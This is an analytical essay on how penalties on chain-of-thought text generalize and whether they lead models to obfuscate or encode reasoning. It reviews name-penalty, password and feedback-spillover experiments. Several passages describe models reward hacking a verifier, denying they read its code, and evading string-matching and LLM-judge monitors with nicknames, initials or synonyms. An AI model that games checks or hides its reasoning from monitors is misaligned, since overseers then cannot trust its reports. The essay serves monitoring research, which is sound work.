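Skaf and colleagues penalized a few first names in training and tested the model on others. They base their claim that models generalize an encoding scheme on this single experiment. First names suit the test because there are thousands of them and readers recognize most of them at once. The names stand in for examples of unwanted behaviour, since a developer who penalizes talk of cheating can list only some of the ways to describe it.

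The experiment used ExploreToM, a collection of computer-generated stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. Characters enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell each other things, and the model has to answer questions such as where a character will look for an object. The story about James and his briefcase is one example. Names matter more in these stories than the asterisk does in multiplication, because the answer depends on who saw what.

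Skaf and colleagues trained GenPRM-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model built to check mathematical solutions step by step. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and, for each weight matrix it adapts, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to those weights. This does not force the model to learn a rule, because a lookup table for a few dozen names would easily fit in the thin matrices. If their rank were 8, for example, and the original matrix were 3,584 numbers wide, each pair would contain about 57,000 numbers, and a model has many such matrices.

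During training, the penalty applied when tokens in the chain of thought exactly matched the tokens of a training name. Every 96 steps, the researchers tested the model on stories that included names not used in training and labelled its traces by hand. They trained the model with ten random seeds. Ten runs give stronger evidence than the three runs of the coin-flip model, but even if all ten had the same outcome, the true rate of that outcome could be as low as about 69%.

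### A reward that requires a right answer

The final reward combines a task score, t, with a name score, n, in a weighted harmonic mean. The task score has a weight of 1 and the name score a weight of 2:

r = 3 / (1/t + 2/n), where n = 1 − f/50

Here f is the number of penalized names in the trace. Skaf and colleagues adopted this formula after a plain sum of the two scores led the model to write random tokens. The table shows why a sum encourages that behavior. For comparison, it uses an ordinary weighted average with the same weights, which is a sum divided by three.

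| Trace | Task score | Name score | Weighted average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no names | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, 10 names | 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Right answer, 25 names | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random tokens, no answer | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

When the reward is the average of the task score and the name score, random tokens earn as much as a correct solution that uses 25 names. They are also easier to produce, since the model can get the full name score on every attempt without understanding the story. With the harmonic mean, a task score of zero makes the reward zero, so the model gains from removing names only when it also answers the question.

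For a right answer, the formula simplifies to 3(50 − f)/(150 − f). The readable trace about James, which uses his name four times, would earn about 0.95, compared with 0.45 under the multiplication formula. A model that guessed between two rooms and wrote no names would average 0.5, and a correct trace earns more than that if it contains fewer than 30 penalized names. The reward therefore favored reasoning about the stories while the model was still finding other ways to refer to people.

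Because the penalty is so gentle, the model also has little reason to remove the last few names. Going from one name to none raises the reward by about 0.013, compared with 0.18 under the multiplication formula. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it writes four penalized names per trace, but only 85% when it writes none, because it sometimes loses track of who is who. Its average reward is 0.85 either way. The KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model departs from its original wording, further discourages each replacement. A model trained on this reward could well keep using some names, which affects how we should expect it to treat new ones.

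### Names became rarer but did not disappear

Skaf and colleagues track four measures over training: the task score, the number of plain names per trace, the share of traces that contain an encoded name, and the mix of strategies the model used to avoid names. No single measure is enough to establish that an encoding generalized. The table shows the pattern we would expect under each of three hypotheses if every character in the test stories had a held-out name.

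| Measure | Memorized substitutions | General avoidance, identity lost | General encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | Unaffected | Falls if the model needs the names | Holds up |
| Plain names per trace | Little change | Fall | Fall |
| Share of traces with a stand-in | Little change | Rises if vague nouns count | Rises |
| Strategies | Little change | "The person", one name for everyone | Initials, nicknames, changed case |

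Use of plain names fell to an intermediate level, and the model used stand-ins for names it had never seen in training. Memorized substitutions alone would not explain this in stories with only held-out names. The fall is hard to interpret, however, because an average can hide several kinds of behaviour.

If the average count dropped from twelve names per trace to six, the model might be replacing half the names in every trace, or all the names in half the traces. Or five of the ten training runs might have produced models that replace every name, while the other five produced models that replace none. In that last case, whether a penalty generalizes would depend largely on luck in training, and a developer who trained once could not predict the result from the average.

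The count also depends on trace length. A model that shortens its reasoning from 400 tokens to 200 might write ten names instead of twenty and still name someone every twenty tokens. The researchers gave a small reward for each token, which discourages shortening, but names per hundred tokens would be a better measure of avoidance.

An intermediate replacement rate also matters for the definition of encoded reasoning, which requires that the monitor fail to detect it. A string-matching monitor needs only one match. If a trace refers to Sharon twelve times and the model replaces each mention independently with a probability of 80%, the chance that no "Sharon" remains is about 7%. At 50%, it is one in 4,096. Real replacements are probably not independent, since a model that has written "S" once tends to keep writing it. Even so, a monitor that searches for "Sharon" would still catch a trace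 with a few stand-ins and one plain "Sharon". Such a trace shows that the habit of replacing names has spread to a new name, but not that the model can hide that name.

### Nicknames, initials and "Raz"

A reader can learn much more from some of the stand-ins that Skaf and colleagues found than from others. The table gives an example of each kind for a story about James, Sharon and Abigail. The examples are invented, except for "Raz", which recurs in the samples.

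| Strategy | What might replace "Sharon" | Does it identify her? |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname | "Shaz" | Yes, for most readers |
| Initial | "S" | Yes, unless another name begins with S |
| Changed case | "sharon" | Yes |
| Chinese transliteration | "莎伦" | Yes, for a reader of Chinese |
| Neutral noun | "the person" | Only with help from the surrounding words |
| Recurring name | "Raz" | Only if nobody else is also called Raz |

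The nickname, the initial, the change of case and the transliteration are all functions of the original name, so a model can apply them to a new name, and two characters will usually get different stand-ins. They are the best evidence for Skaf and colleagues' claim about a general encoding scheme. They are also conventions that people use every day. Schulz and colleagues, describing the same study, observe that its models avoid the flagged words while their reasoning stays legible.

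"Raz" is different because it does not depend on the name it replaces. A model that has learned to write it for James can write it for Sharon without a rule for turning one name into another. Whether this preserves the reasoning depends on what the model calls the other characters. If Sharon is "Raz", James is "J" and Abigail is "A", a reader can still tell all three apart. If Sharon and Abigail are both "Raz", each mention preserves about 0.92 of 1.58 bits, as "he" and "she" did in the earlier example.

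With everyone called "Raz", the trace might read, "Raz put the briefcase in the conference room. Raz left. Raz moved it to the staff room." A reader who has not seen the story cannot tell from this who has a false belief about the briefcase. But the model still has the story in its context, with every name intact, and can look back at it. A correct answer after such a trace therefore does not show that the model got any information from "Raz".

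A stand-in may appear simply because "left the room" needs a subject and the KL penalty discourages ungrammatical gaps. In the multiplication runs, the model kept writing a sign between the numbers even though the later steps didn't need it, and "Raz" could be filling a gap in the same way. The word's presence shows that the model avoided the name while still writing more or less normal English, but not that the word helped it answer.

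### Encoding or confusion?

Some of the samples labelled as encodings look more like confusion about which character is which. The two are hard to tell apart by reading alone, because a labeller who sees Sharon called "Shannon" can read it as a nickname, a disguised spelling or a mistake. A person who knows the story will usually guess which character the model meant, and can then take a mistake for an encoding.

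Checking consistency would help show whether a stand-in works as a code, since a code should refer to the same character throughout the trace. Even occasional inconsistency can lose a lot of information. Suppose each of three characters has a stand-in that refers to the right person 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.92 bits, so the stand-in preserves only 0.66 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the character. In a story with several departures and returns, errors at that rate could easily change the answer.

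The training reward discourages the model from confusing penalized names. A trace that mixes up James and Abigail will often lead to a wrong answer, which makes the harmonic mean zero, so training reinforces stand-ins that are at least compatible with answering correctly. Held-out names were not subject to this selection. If the model has learned to write initials, the benefit carries over, because initials distinguish Sharon from Peter as well as they distinguish James from Abigail. But if it has learned to write "Raz" and keep track of one person by context, nothing in training ensured that this would work with new names.

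A high task score on the test stories would therefore be better evidence than a high score in training, but it would not establish that the model encodes names in the full sense, with stand-ins that carry the identities. The surrounding words might carry them instead, or the model might work out the answer internally from the names in the story.

### What avoidance alone would produce

The variety of stand-ins has a simple possible explanation: the model may have learned to avoid names in general and then written whatever it would otherwise have found most natural. The KL penalty makes this explanation precise. For a single choice of token, the probabilities that maximize expected reward minus the KL charge are

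π(token) ∝ π_base(token) · e^(reward(token)/τ)

where π_base is the starting model's probability and τ the strength of the charge. Suppose that training lowers the value of all first names by the same amount, 3τ, and that this extends to "Sharon". With invented starting probabilities, the result is:

| Next word | Starting model | After general avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| "Sharon" | 90% | 31% |
| "she" | 6% | 41% |
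| "S" | 2% | 14% |
| "the person" | 1% | 7% |
| Anything else | 1% | 7% |

Initials become seven times as common in this example, although the model has only learned to write names less often. The alternatives to names all become more common, in the same proportions to one another as before. The plain name also survives at an intermediate level. A labeller comparing checkpoints would see names decline and several kinds of stand-in become common, which is roughly what Skaf and colleagues describe.

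The calculation is greatly simplified, because a real model makes thousands of choices in sequence and the answer depends on all of them. But it suggests a way to distinguish avoidance from encoding. If the model only avoids names, "she" should remain about three times as common as "S". If it has also learned that a stand-in must identify someone, "S" should become more common relative to "she", especially in stories where two characters are women. The mix of strategies at successive checkpoints would suit this comparison if the labels include pronouns and the series begins with the untrained model.

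Comparing the ten runs would also help. If one run nearly always uses initials and another nearly always uses lower case, each has probably settled on its own scheme, even though the average shows a mixture. If every run mixes initials, neutral nouns and "Raz" within the same story, "a general tendency to avoid writing names" would better describe what the runs have learned than "a general encoding scheme".

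### A penalized name in a test story

Some test stories may have contained both penalized and held-out names. In such a story, a model that has only memorized encodings for the penalized names can produce the same averages as one that has learned a general rule. Suppose a trace has six mentions of James, whose name was penalized, and six of Sharon, whose name was not. A model that has only memorized "J" for "James" will write six plain names, all of them "Sharon". A model that applies a general rule half the time will also write about six. Distinguishing the two models requires counting "Sharon" separately, because their totals are about the same.

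The same problem affects the share of traces with an encoded name. Skaf and colleagues label one strategy "Training name encoding", which could mean two things. It could mean that a penalized name occurs in a test story and the model uses a stand-in for it. If such traces count toward the share, memorized substitutions can raise it without any transfer to new names. The label could also mean that the model refers to a new character with a stand-in it learned for a penalized name, as when it writes "J" for Sharon because it used to write "J" for James. That would be a kind of transfer, since the model avoids a name that was never penalized, but it would not be a rule for encoding new names. A reader who knew how initials work would think "J" was someone else.

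Leaving out every trace with this label, and every story that contains a penalized name, would give a smaller but much clearer figure. Either way, the initials, transliterations and nicknames of held-out names in the samples are examples of transfer. But the mixing makes it uncertain how common they are, and so how far the rise in encoded names reflects a general rule.

### Are the new names load-bearing?

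The paper's only causal test is the prefill test on coin flips. Skaf and colleagues' December 2025 revision still has no such test for names. For names, the evidence that the model uses what it writes comes from outside the paper.

Penalizing a small set of names led a model to write nicknames or filler tokens for names it had never seen in training, according to one of the researchers behind the names experiment. The researcher reported this in the discussion under a forum post, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, which concerns penalties applied only to a model's final output. The post's writers expected steganography to be difficult to produce in their setting because other researchers, including McCarthy, had struggled to induce it through reinforcement learning. The researcher replied that their team had partnered with McCarthy and colleagues and had some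 success, adding that "we recently confirmed that these filler-names can be load bearing".

The remark about load-bearing names is hard to assess because it comes without figures, a description of the test or an example, and no published data appear to support it. The claim is also only that such names *can* be load-bearing, which would be true even if changing one had altered the answer in only a few stories.

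The same researcher gave a reason to expect that the model doesn't need many of the mentions of a name to work out the answer. The suggestion was to have the model recap the story after its reasoning and penalize names only in the recap, to see whether stand-ins would appear there. But by then the model has already worked out the answer and no longer needs the names, so a penalty would probably teach it to leave them out instead of replacing them.

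That argument also applies to parts of the chain of thought. A trace might establish in its second sentence that Sharon was outside when the briefcase moved, then mention her five more times while restating the conclusion. The answer could depend on the stand-in for her name in the second sentence but not on the other five. An experimenter who altered one of those five and saw no effect would conclude that the stand-ins don't matter, while one who altered the second sentence might conclude that they do. The test therefore has to cover mentions throughout the trace, and its result is a proportion rather than a yes or no.

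The experiment should also treat the strategies separately. When initials stand in for names, swapping one initial for another should produce a particular wrong answer. When everyone is "Raz", there is no second stand-in to swap, so the experimenter would have to change the description attached to the name, for example by writing that the Raz who left the room was the one who moved the briefcase. If that changes the answer, the reasoning depends on the description, and the name may still be only a placeholder.

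Another commenter in the discussion separates obfuscated from steganographic reasoning by whether the model has to think out loud. To evade a monitor, a model would probably have to encode its reasoning if it can't do the task without writing that reasoning down, but not otherwise. A question about what Sharon thinks James believes after several people have come and gone is more likely to need written reasoning than one about a single departure and return. Comparing accuracy with and without a chain of thought for each type of question would show where a load-bearing test is worth running.

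### One class and one task

The evidence for transfer is strongest for avoidance. Penalizing a few names also reduced the model's use of other names that had never been penalized. Memorized replacements for the penalized names cannot explain why the model reduced a held-out name to its own initial or wrote it in Chinese characters. The starting model could already produce such forms, so the penalty only had to make the model use them for names in general, which it did to some extent.

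The evidence for a faithful encoding is weaker. Some stand-ins clearly preserve the identity of a new character, but others may not, and the paper does not test whether the model relies on any of them. An average over test names also can't support the phrase "all members of the class", because the model might abbreviate common English names reliably and leave unusual ones unchanged. Names that are also ordinary words, such as Grace or Mark, could behave differently too, since putting them in lower case changes their apparent meaning. Separate results for each held-out name would show whether the rule covers the whole class or only the names most similar to those in training.

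First names also make generalization unusually easy. Their boundaries are fairly clear, they appear in the same places in a sentence, and many have short forms. A model that has learned to write "J" for "James" needs to change very little to write "S" for "Sharon". Both names occur in the same kind of story, followed by the same kind of question, so the experiment measures transfer to a new string while almost everything else stays the same.

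## Why would a penalty change text it was never applied to?

When Skaf and colleagues penalized names such as "James", their model also made less use of names such as "Sharon", which were never penalized. The penalty applied only to the listed strings, so the explanation must lie in what training changed inside the model. Several changes would have lowered the penalty equally well in training but affected other text differently. The same question arises from another set of experiments, in which researchers penalized a word only in a model's final output, but the model also used it less in its reasoning.

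### One word or a whole class

The simplest possibility is that training makes the penalized tokens less likely everywhere and changes nothing else. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that when training penalizes a token the model has just written, the logit of that token falls and the logit of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability.

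Suppose that at some point in a story the model gives "James" a probability of 90%, "he" 6% and "J" 2%. Apart from a common factor, penalizing "James" lowers its logit by 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and raises the logit of "he" by 0.9 × 0.06, or 0.054, and that of "J" by 0.018. "Sharon" hardly fits there, so its logit barely rises. In another story, where Sharon is the one who leaves the room, her name would be as likely as before. If the penalty only lowered particular tokens, then, it would have no effect on held-out names, and "James" should also become rarer in text unrelated to the stories, such as an answer about King James.

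A held-out name could still become rarer just because it shares a token with a penalized name. Models often split a less common name into several tokens, and Skaf and colleagues applied the penalty to every token in a complete match. If "Shannon" were on the list and began with the same token as "Sharon", both names might become rarer without the model learning anything about names in general. Testing names that share no tokens with the penalized ones would rule out this explanation.

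The calculation above treats each logit as a number that training can adjust separately. In a real network, the logits come from a hidden state, a long list of numbers computed by weights shared by every token. To write "James", the model has to find the right character in the story and copy the name. If the same weights do this for all names, then training that weakens them on a story about James also weakens them for a story about Sharon.

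A toy model shows how far this might spread. Let the hidden state before "James" be n + j, where n is present whenever a first name comes next and j is particular to James. Before "Sharon" it is n + s. Assume that n, j and s are equally large and don't overlap, and that one set of weights turns the hidden state into a tendency to write the name in full. Penalizing "James" subtracts a multiple of n + j from those weights. The tendency to write "James" falls by two units, one for each part, and the tendency to write "Sharon" falls by one, through n alone. If training penalizes m different names once each, the effect on n adds up while the effect on each particular part does not:

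fall for a held-out name / fall for a penalized name = m / (m + 1)

The ratio is 50% for one penalized name, 83% for five and 95% for twenty. The true proportions are unknown, but a longer list should produce more transfer, because the names on it have little in common except that they are names. This prediction can be tested. The logic task, in which the model misspelled "tumpus" but not "rompus", fits the lower end of this scale, though it was not a clean test.

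*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds a similar dependence on overlapping hidden states in a theoretical analysis of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that raises the probability of one response in a pair relative to the other. The probability of any third response to the same prompt shifts according to how its hidden states align with those of the pair. The result concerns responses to a single prompt, so it supports the general mechanism but does not show that it carries over from one story to the next.

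A looser parallel is emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar internal directions in separately trained models and used them to suppress the misbehaviour across models. We would expect this if narrow training acts on a broad representation that the model already has. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect much more brittle. Representations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and some of the apparent misbehaviour may have reflected surface features of the training data.

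For names, the best clue is when stand-ins became more common. Skaf and colleagues report that this happened in both the training and test stories almost as soon as the penalty began. If the model had first memorized stand-ins name by name and only later found a rule, the increase should have come later in the test stories. The researchers tested the model only every 96 steps, so they could have missed a short delay, and penalized names in the test stories could have produced some of the early rise. They also say that accuracy dipped as names became rare and recovered as the model learned stand-ins, which would mean that the model learned to avoid names before it learned to replace them, but elsewhere they describe the task scores as roughly constant. They did not examine the model's internals, and they write that they do not fully understand which internal representations set the limits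 of transfer.

### Can a penalty create a class of its own?

First names form a class that the model had learned before any penalty was applied, but an older experiment used strings that had only the penalty in common. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) worried that training a model never to output a secret might teach it the secret. He gave Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, random passwords of 16 tokens each, drawn from an alphabet of 26 tokens.

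Training had three phases. First, the model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords extremely unlikely after "regular", showing each one 60 times. The model could learn this only by memorizing the passwords. Finally, he trained it to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse", while continuing to suppress all 2,560 after "regular". The remaining 128, which Roger calls held-out, never appeared after "reverse". Unlike "Sharon", they had been penalized many times, but no training had rewarded the model for writing them.

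After "reverse", a model that had learned nothing usable about these 128 passwords would have given each correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The actual figure was 13% higher on average, or about 4.3%. This difference compounds over 16 tokens (1.13^16 ≈ 7), so a complete held-out password was typically about seven times as likely as chance, though still far too unlikely for anyone to guess. The effect was consistent across eight runs and statistically significant.

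It was also fragile, appearing only in some Pythia models and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the total. It required the two prefixes and freezing half of the network in the second phase, so that the memorized passwords would remain retrievable in other contexts. (Roger mostly writes that he froze the second half, but in one place he writes the first.) He measured it at its peak in the third phase, but random passwords that never repeated in training stayed slightly below chance on the same measure, so choosing the peak can't easily account for the result.

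The passwords were random, so a rule about their content could not link the held-out ones to the others, but they had all been treated the same way in the second phase. The most likely explanation is that the penalty suppressed the passwords but also added weak information that they belonged to one group, so training the model to produce most of the group made the rest slightly more likely.

For string penalties, this suggests that a model could learn "things that reduce reward" as a class. A model later rewarded for writing "James" and "Abigail" in full might then also return to writing other names from the penalized list. But Roger's result does not extend beyond the penalized strings, so it can't explain why "Sharon" became rarer. The pre-existing class of first names remains the better explanation. Roger used DPO because reinforcement learning would have taken much longer to make the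 model memorize the passwords. He expected long reinforcement learning runs to give the same result, but did not test this.

### Why a rule is easier to find than a table

A shared representation can explain why the model avoids a new name, but it doesn't determine what the model writes instead. Similarly, Skaf and colleagues consider the pressure to avoid penalized strings clear, but say the pull toward a particular stand-in is poorly understood.

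Which alternative a penalty favors depends partly on which was already likely. In the calculation with "James", the logit of "he" rises three times as much as that of "J", so penalties alone widen the lead of the most common alternative. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result: when a few continuations hold nearly all the probability and an update penalizes one of them, most of the probability it loses goes to the others. To overtake a common alternative, a rare one needs another advantage, such as leading to right answers more often. "J" has that advantage over "he" in a story with two men.

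Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from penalties alone. They trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems. In one condition they updated the models only on wrong answers, so training never directly reinforced a correct solution. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, normally reasons at length before answering, but they trained and tested it with this mode turned off. After training only on wrong answers, it solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it reached with the mode on. Training only on right answers brought no such gain. They conclude that penalties mainly refine knowledge the model already has. The experiment did not test wording, but the same process would favour initials and nicknames, which the model already knows, over an invented code.

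A general rule also gets more feedback than any single entry in a table. Suppose the training set contains twenty penalized names and each story uses three of them. James then appears in 15% of the stories, so the model gets feedback on a stand-in for "James" only from those, but it gets feedback on a rule such as "write the initial" from every story. The model has to find the rule by chance only once, because shared weights then make initials more likely for the other names. To build a table, it would have to make twenty such discoveries. This advantage depends on the model already having a suitable rule. The coin-flip runs, where no familiar convention turned heads into another letter, often stalled.

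An accident in the early experiments with names shows how easily a skill can be recruited. Skaf and colleagues originally gave the model a prompt with sample answers in lower case, such as "wooden desk drawer". They also wrote the start of its reasoning, which included a reminder to give the final answer in lower case. They only wanted to make the answers easier to extract. Early in training, the model followed the instruction as intended, writing in one trace that the answer was "cardboard box" in lower case, as requested.

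By the middle of training, the model was also writing names in lower case, as in "does mason know about the upcoming port of call?" The researchers had never asked for this, but it kept the string match from detecting the names. The prompt had presumably made lower-case words likelier throughout the response, and the penalty then favoured lower-case names over capitalized ones. The researchers wanted to study the penalty's effect alone, so they regarded this as contamination and removed every mention of answer format from later prompts.

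The same run later moved on to initials, also in lower case. In a sample from the end of training, Peyton is "p" and Mason is "m", but Julia and Joshua are both "j". A table with a separate stand-in for each character would have distinguished Julia from Joshua. We would expect this collision if the model applied a rule to each name without regard to the others. This is only a sample from one early run, but it suggests that the model can settle on a ready-made rule even where the rule loses information that the question depends on.

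The episode also shows that the choice of stand-in may depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the penalty. Two developers who banned the same names might get different encodings because one asked for answers in capitals.

### A penalty on the output alone

In the experiments so far, penalizing some strings in the chain of thought also affected others. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that the chain of thought changed even when the penalty covered none of it, an effect the researchers call feedback spillover. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The reward was the sum of a task reward and a penalty computed only on the final output.

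In the simplest task, the model is given descriptions of some objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and told whether each one activates a detector. It has to work out whether a new object would activate the detector, then give the answer with a brief explanation. Each use of "detector" in the answer or explanation incurred a fixed penalty, up to a maximum total. The word also became much rarer in the reasoning, which was not penalized, and in some runs it disappeared from the reasoning altogether.

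The other task gave the model an opportunity to cheat. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones, then submit its answer to a program, verifier.py, by typing a command. The program compared the answer with a stored value named GROUND_TRUTH. The researchers had shifted this value by a random amount, so the correct answer always failed. To succeed, the model had to open the file and read the value, or change the program to accept any answer.

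When the researchers penalized "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the chain of thought, which was not penalized. The model succeeded as often as before. It still read the number from the file, but in its chain of thought it usually called the number the "answer". As with the multiplication signs, the replacement was an ordinary near-synonym that a string match would miss but a person could easily understand.

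They then replaced the banned phrase with a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which graded whether the model's explanations of its commands mentioned reading the verifier's code. The judge never saw the commands or the chain of thought. Over training, the model mentioned reading the code less often in its explanations and also in its chain of thought. In one printed example, it wrote that the user "hasn't provided the actual code" in the same turn that it read the code. The runs without a penalty showed no such denials.

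The reasoning changed differently than it had with the banned phrase. Early in training, the model openly wrote that it had read the verifier. Later, it worked through the puzzle again without mentioning the file or using a stand-in that a reader could decode. The honest method it described could not have produced a passing answer.

The success rate was 93.8% without the judge's penalty and 82.6% with it. An honest count could not pass, so these figures measure cheating almost directly. A commenter pointed out that the judge's score for talk of cheating in the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while success dropped by 11 points. In relative terms, cheating fell by about 12% and talk of it by about 60%. The commenter suggested that training with rewards that encourage concealment might reduce performance too much to be competitive, or that the penalty might have reduced the bad behaviour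 as intended.

One of the researchers replied with a longer run. After 40,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 in the original runs, the score for the reasoning had dropped to 0.05 and the success rate was 87%. The extra training seems to have let the model recover some of the lost reward while its reasoning mentioned the verifier even less. This was a single run, and the unpenalized runs used for comparison were only a quarter as long, but it counts against the idea that the model was gradually giving up cheating.

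### Shared weights and earlier words

The researchers propose two causes, which can operate together. One is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes "detector" less likely in the output may also make it less likely in the reasoning. A penalty on "James" could spread to "Sharon" through the same mechanism, but between names rather than between parts of a response. Even the simplest kind of learning, which lowers one token's probability everywhere, would spread the penalty's effect to the reasoning, although it could not affect a held-out name.

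The other cause is that a model writes its output after its reasoning and conditions the output on that reasoning. Language models tend to repeat words already in the text. Suppose 80% of outputs contain "detector" when the reasoning does, but only 30% when the reasoning does not, and each output containing the word receives a penalty of 0.5. The average penalty is then 0.40 when the reasoning contains the word and 0.15 when it does not. Training will therefore favour reasoning that avoids the word, even if a separate model writes the output.

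To separate the two, the researchers tried a simplified version of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. One model, the "mind", writes the chain of thought, and another, the "face", reads it and writes the output. They have separate weights, so an update to the face can't change the mind directly. In the detector task, this sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. The researchers see this as some evidence for the method. They also see its incomplete success as some evidence that conditioning, which separate weights don't prevent, contributes to spillover.

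They have an idea for removing this second cause, which follows from the way REINFORCE assigns credit. The method multiplies the total reward by the gradient of the log probability of everything the model wrote. A model writes its reasoning first and its output second, so

log p(reasoning, output) = log p(reasoning) + log p(output | reasoning)

Write g_CoT for the gradient of the first term on the right and g_out for that of the second. The reward also has two parts, r_task for success and r_pen for the penalty, which is zero or negative. Leaving out the learning rate, the update is

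(r_task + r_pen) · (g_CoT + g_out)

Multiplying this out gives four products. One of them, r_pen · g_CoT, makes reasoning less likely when a penalized output follows it. The proposal is to leave that product out:

r_task · g_CoT + (r_task + r_pen) · g_out

Suppose two attempts both earn 1 for a correct answer, but the first loses 0.5 for using the banned word in its output. Their rewards are then 0.5 and 1. If training compares each reward with the average, 0.75, the ordinary update discourages the first attempt's reasoning with a weight of 0.25 and encourages the second's with the same weight, although both led to the right answer. The changed update compares only the task rewards when it adjusts the reasoning, and these are equal, so it neither encourages nor discourages either chain of thought. It still includes the penalty when it adjusts the outputs, so the model still learns to drop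 the word there.

Over a model's own samples, g_CoT averages to zero, so if the reasoning had no influence on the penalty, the missing product would also average to zero and leaving it out would make no difference in the long run. The product has a consistent effect only when the reasoning changes how likely the banned word is to appear later, which is the effect of conditioning.

Shared weights remain a problem, because g_out still changes the weights that write the reasoning. The changed update and the separate models therefore deal with different causes:

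| Set-up | Spillover through shared weights | Spillover through conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary update | Possible | Possible |
| One model, changed update | Possible | Blocked |
| Mind and face, ordinary update | Blocked | Possible |
| Mind and face, changed update | Blocked | Blocked |

Running all four on the same task would show how much each cause contributes. The research note reports results only for the two rows with the ordinary update. The changed update adds little computation, but it requires the penalty and the task reward to be separate numbers. A developer who gives each response a single grade for both correctness and tone has no separate penalty to leave out.

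Separate models use more memory and computation, because both sets of weights have to stay in memory and the face has to process the reasoning again before continuing from it. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual computation. Their unoptimized runs on the cheating task took 30% longer. A smaller model might be enough for the face.

### Is it just one word, or one small model?

Several readers doubted how much the spillover results show. One objected that a ban on a single word is too easy to satisfy. Training could lower that word's logit in every context by changing only the last step of the network, which turns the hidden state into logits. The word would then disappear from the reasoning even though the model had not learned to conceal anything. The same reader suggested giving the reasoning and the output separate vocabularies, so that lowering a word's logit in one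 would not affect the other.

The researchers agreed that this was a strong reason to distrust the single-word results on their own, and said it was their main reason for using a judge. A model can talk about reading the verifier in countless ways, so there is no single token for training to make less likely. The judge runs are therefore better evidence that spillover can affect a topic, and the denials in the output suggest that the model learned something more specific than avoiding a phrase. By contrast, the model's switch from "ground truth" to "answer" is about what we would expect if training had made one phrase less likely and the model had used the most common alternative instead.

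The other main objection was about model size. A commenter expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between their reasoning and their final response. A small model such as Qwen3-4B might barely distinguish them, so a penalty on one would affect the other. The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with models of several sizes. Another proposal was to tell the model that the penalty applies only to its output and see whether spillover changes. The researchers answered that they hadn't tried other models but planned to.

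Models do treat the two parts differently in at least one respect. They are poor at following instructions about their reasoning, but *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) cites earlier tests in which they readily followed such instructions in their final outputs. This doesn't settle the objection, because a model can respond differently to an instruction in the two parts and still use many of the same weights to write both.

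Some evidence comes from larger models, though it concerns a different kind of reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on rewards that depended only on the output and contradicted the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but responses were rewarded for exceeding it. All three models learned to exceed the limit every time, sometimes threefold, while their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. Across all tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward.

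So a reward on the output alone can leave a much larger model with uninformative reasoning. But this differs from the spillover seen in Qwen3-4B, because no word was penalized and the reasoning did not pick up the output's new habit. In the word-limit task, the output changed completely while the reasoning still followed the prompt. That separation is closer to what the commenter expected of larger models, but it leaves open whether penalizing a word in the output would make a model of that size avoid it in its reasoning too.

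The researchers also accepted several caveats about the cheating task. Cheating was easy and always necessary, the model trained on only one kind of puzzle, and they had designed the reward to encourage concealment. But they said the effect had not been hard to find. "Detector" and "ground truth" were the first strings they tried, and only the judge's instructions took a few attempts.

Whether spillover can produce an encoding depends most on how easy the cheating is. A model that only has to print a file and copy a number needs almost no written reasoning, so it can leave the subject out with little loss in performance. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accepts both proposed causes but considers it unclear whether such indirect pressure could produce encoded reasoning. One commenter suggested a version of the detector task that would test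 this. One detector might respond to warm colours, another to soft objects and a third to round ones, while a final detector responds only when the first and at least one of the others do. The model would have to track several intermediate results, probably too many for a model of this size without writing them down. If the output penalty still removed "detector" from the reasoning and the model still answered correctly, it would need some other way to record which detectors had responded. An experimenter could then alter that record to see whether the answer changed.

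## Would a habit learned from harmless bans carry over to harmful reasoning?

A developer that shows customers a model's raw reasoning might well penalize swearing in it. Skaf and colleagues worry that even a trivial ban like this could teach a model to keep unwelcome content out of its reasoning, and that the model might later do the same with a dangerous plan. They leave the question of whether obfuscation transfers in this way to future work.

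The worry combines four claims:

1. The ban teaches the model a general rule instead of a list of substitutions.
2. The rule extends past the banned class, for example from swear words to talk of sabotage.
3. The model follows the rule where no penalty applies.
4. The rule lets the model disguise reasoning complex enough to matter.

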